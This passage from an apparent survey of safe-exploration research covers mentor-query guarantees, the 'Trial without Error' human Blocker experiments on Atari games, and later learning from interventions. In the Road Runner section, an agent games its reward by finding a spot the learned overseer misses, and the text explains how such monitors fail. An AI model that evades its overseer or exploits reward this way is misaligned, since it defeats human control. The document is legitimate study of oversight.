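| 3 (the simulated robot) | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 12 (a drone) | 59% | 10⁵² steps |

The 2024 algorithm asks even more often. Its share falls like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, though its risk falls slightly faster, like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

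Local generalisation is also hard to satisfy near sharp boundaries. If a step forward is safe at one point and fatal 10 centimetres further on, $L$ has to be at least 10 per metre, and the bound on risk grows in proportion to $L$. Plaut and colleagues reply that distance doesn't have to be physical. If a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1-millimetre spot is not, a good description of the two would place them far apart. The agent doesn't have to know that description, but the guarantee depends on its ability to tell how far a new state is from those it has recorded.

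The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's choices determine which states it meets, so it might avoid disaster but end up where there is little reward. Because the agent never observes the risks, its guarantee holds for every set of risks that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose a set that reflects the environment's transition probabilities and use it to prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. They believe this is the first such result for infinitely many states. Total regret grows with the same power of $T$, $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, that Ortner and Ryabko obtained in 2012 for environments where every error is recoverable.

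The three approaches ask different things of the helper:

| Approach | Does the rate of requests fall to zero? | What the helper must get right | If the helper makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Yes, as the horizon grows, with a known bound | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | The agent may be in a trap at once |
| Cohen and Hutter | Yes, over time, at an unknown rate | Never cause the catastrophe | The event now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer restrains the agent |
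| Plaut and colleagues | Yes, as the run gets longer, with a known bound | Choose a safe action in the state at hand | The agent may repeat the mistake in similar states |

In all three cases, the helper only has to behave safely, which can be easier than recognising that someone else is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor whose own actions would never lead to a disaster might still fail to see that an agent's unfamiliar sequence of actions leads to one.

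### A human who blocks catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the harder kind of oversight on three Atari games. A person watched every frame and checked each action before it took effect. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network that had learned to imitate these decisions, took over the supervision permanently, and no more human labour was needed.

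| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

At the reduced rate, the Road Runner agent still died about 100 times per million frames. An earlier Blocker had allowed many more deaths. In this game, an agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level and earns more points than it would on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying at that moment, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger in such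 an unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A small error rate on ordinary play is therefore not enough. If a catastrophe earns reward, an agent that keeps exploring will tend to find the cases its overseer misses. The Blocker's task in Pong was simpler, and it still worked even against an agent that had previously learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

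Without blocking, agents that received very large penalties kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, the cause was the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe. While the agent was learning, it attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The attempts stopped completely only when Saunders and colleagues froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices.

They estimate the labour needed as the time per observation, times the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker has to see. For Pong this was

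$$0.8\text{ seconds}\times166\times120\approx4.4\text{ hours}.$$

An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. By the same calculation, a person would have to watch it continuously for about 110 days to train the overseer. So an overseer takes more human time to train when the agent is safer. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that the labour would take a year or more. At the Pong speed, it would take about two and a half years.

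The experiments also included only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. In the sledge example, stepping in at the bend is too late, so the overseer would have to stop the agent at the summit, which requires knowing where the slope leads.

### Learning from interventions since 2017

Saunders and colleagues suggested several ways to reduce the labour, including agents that seek out catastrophes early and overseers who step in only when the agent nears unfamiliar states. They also thought that an agent with a good model of its environment might predict a catastrophe without having to cause it. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combines such a model with human intervention.

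Other researchers had the human do more of the teaching. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) uses human demonstrations as well as interventions. It also describes a method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to recognise and avoid states it cannot leave by itself. It asks for help if it enters one, so a person does not have to watch it constantly. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The approach suits a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table, because a person can put the object back, but it does not help if the first such state is fatal.

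Recent work on physical robots follows a similar pattern. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods that learn from human interventions. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, while HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections and trains on them. Both generally still need a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene, which corrective action to take, and when to return control, with a person ready to take over. This saves labour, but the second agent also has to learn what is dangerous, so it faces the same difficulty as the Blocker.

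### Is safety in the limit the most one can promise?

*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. It considers an agent that correctly infers from its observations what people want. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince the agent that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance that they will write exactly that sequence. The agent's probability of staying safe for its whole life is therefore less than one. The author accepts this risk as negligible and expects that the agent would still be safe in the limit, because it could learn to allow for a low rate of flipped bits.

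The first part of the argument is sound, but it has little to do with learning values. It applies to any probability-one guarantee about a physical machine, including the barrier learner's, since a flipped bit could mark an unsafe pair as safe again. It also doesn't show how large the risk is. If the chance of a harmful flip is one in 10¹⁵ per day, the risk over a century is about 4 in 100 billion.

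The claim about the limit needs the further assumption that corruption gets harder as the agent gathers evidence. If the same few flipped bits could always make the agent dangerous, and had the same small chance of flipping each day, a machine that ran forever would almost surely become dangerous again and again. One commenter thinks corruption plausibly would get harder, because an agent with more data would need more false data to change its conclusions. That argument applies to false observations but not to a flipped bit in the part of the program that chooses actions.

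Another commenter, who writes as the designer of the delegative algorithm, replies that this method is safe "not just asymptotically". The commenter is right that a guarantee can fall between safety with probability one and safety only in the limit. For a given horizon, Kosoy's theorem bounds both the regret and the probability of more than a chosen number of delegations. But it does not guarantee safety with probability one, because the agent may remove the true hypothesis. The theorem also assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. The comment extends this assumption to states in which the advisor or the channel to it has become corrupted, which rules out the kind of event the post is about. The commenter mentions a later version that allows a small probability of such failures.

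Cohen and Hutter's theorem also answers the post's question because it limits the probability of ever causing a new kind of disaster, but it gives no rate for learning to perform well. A third commenter expects that a value learner, at least in a Markov decision process, could also be guaranteed a high probability of being nearly optimal by a given finite time.

The commenters also disagree about how common irreversible actions are. The defender of delegation suggests extending the result beyond finite environments by assuming that, apart from rare catastrophes, the agent can always return to a good path in reasonable time. Someone objects that such a recovery is usually impossible in the real world. The defender answers that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. Neither offers evidence, and the answer probably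 differs between tasks. For example, a courier can usually drive back after a wrong turn, but a surgeon who cuts an artery may have only minutes to repair it.
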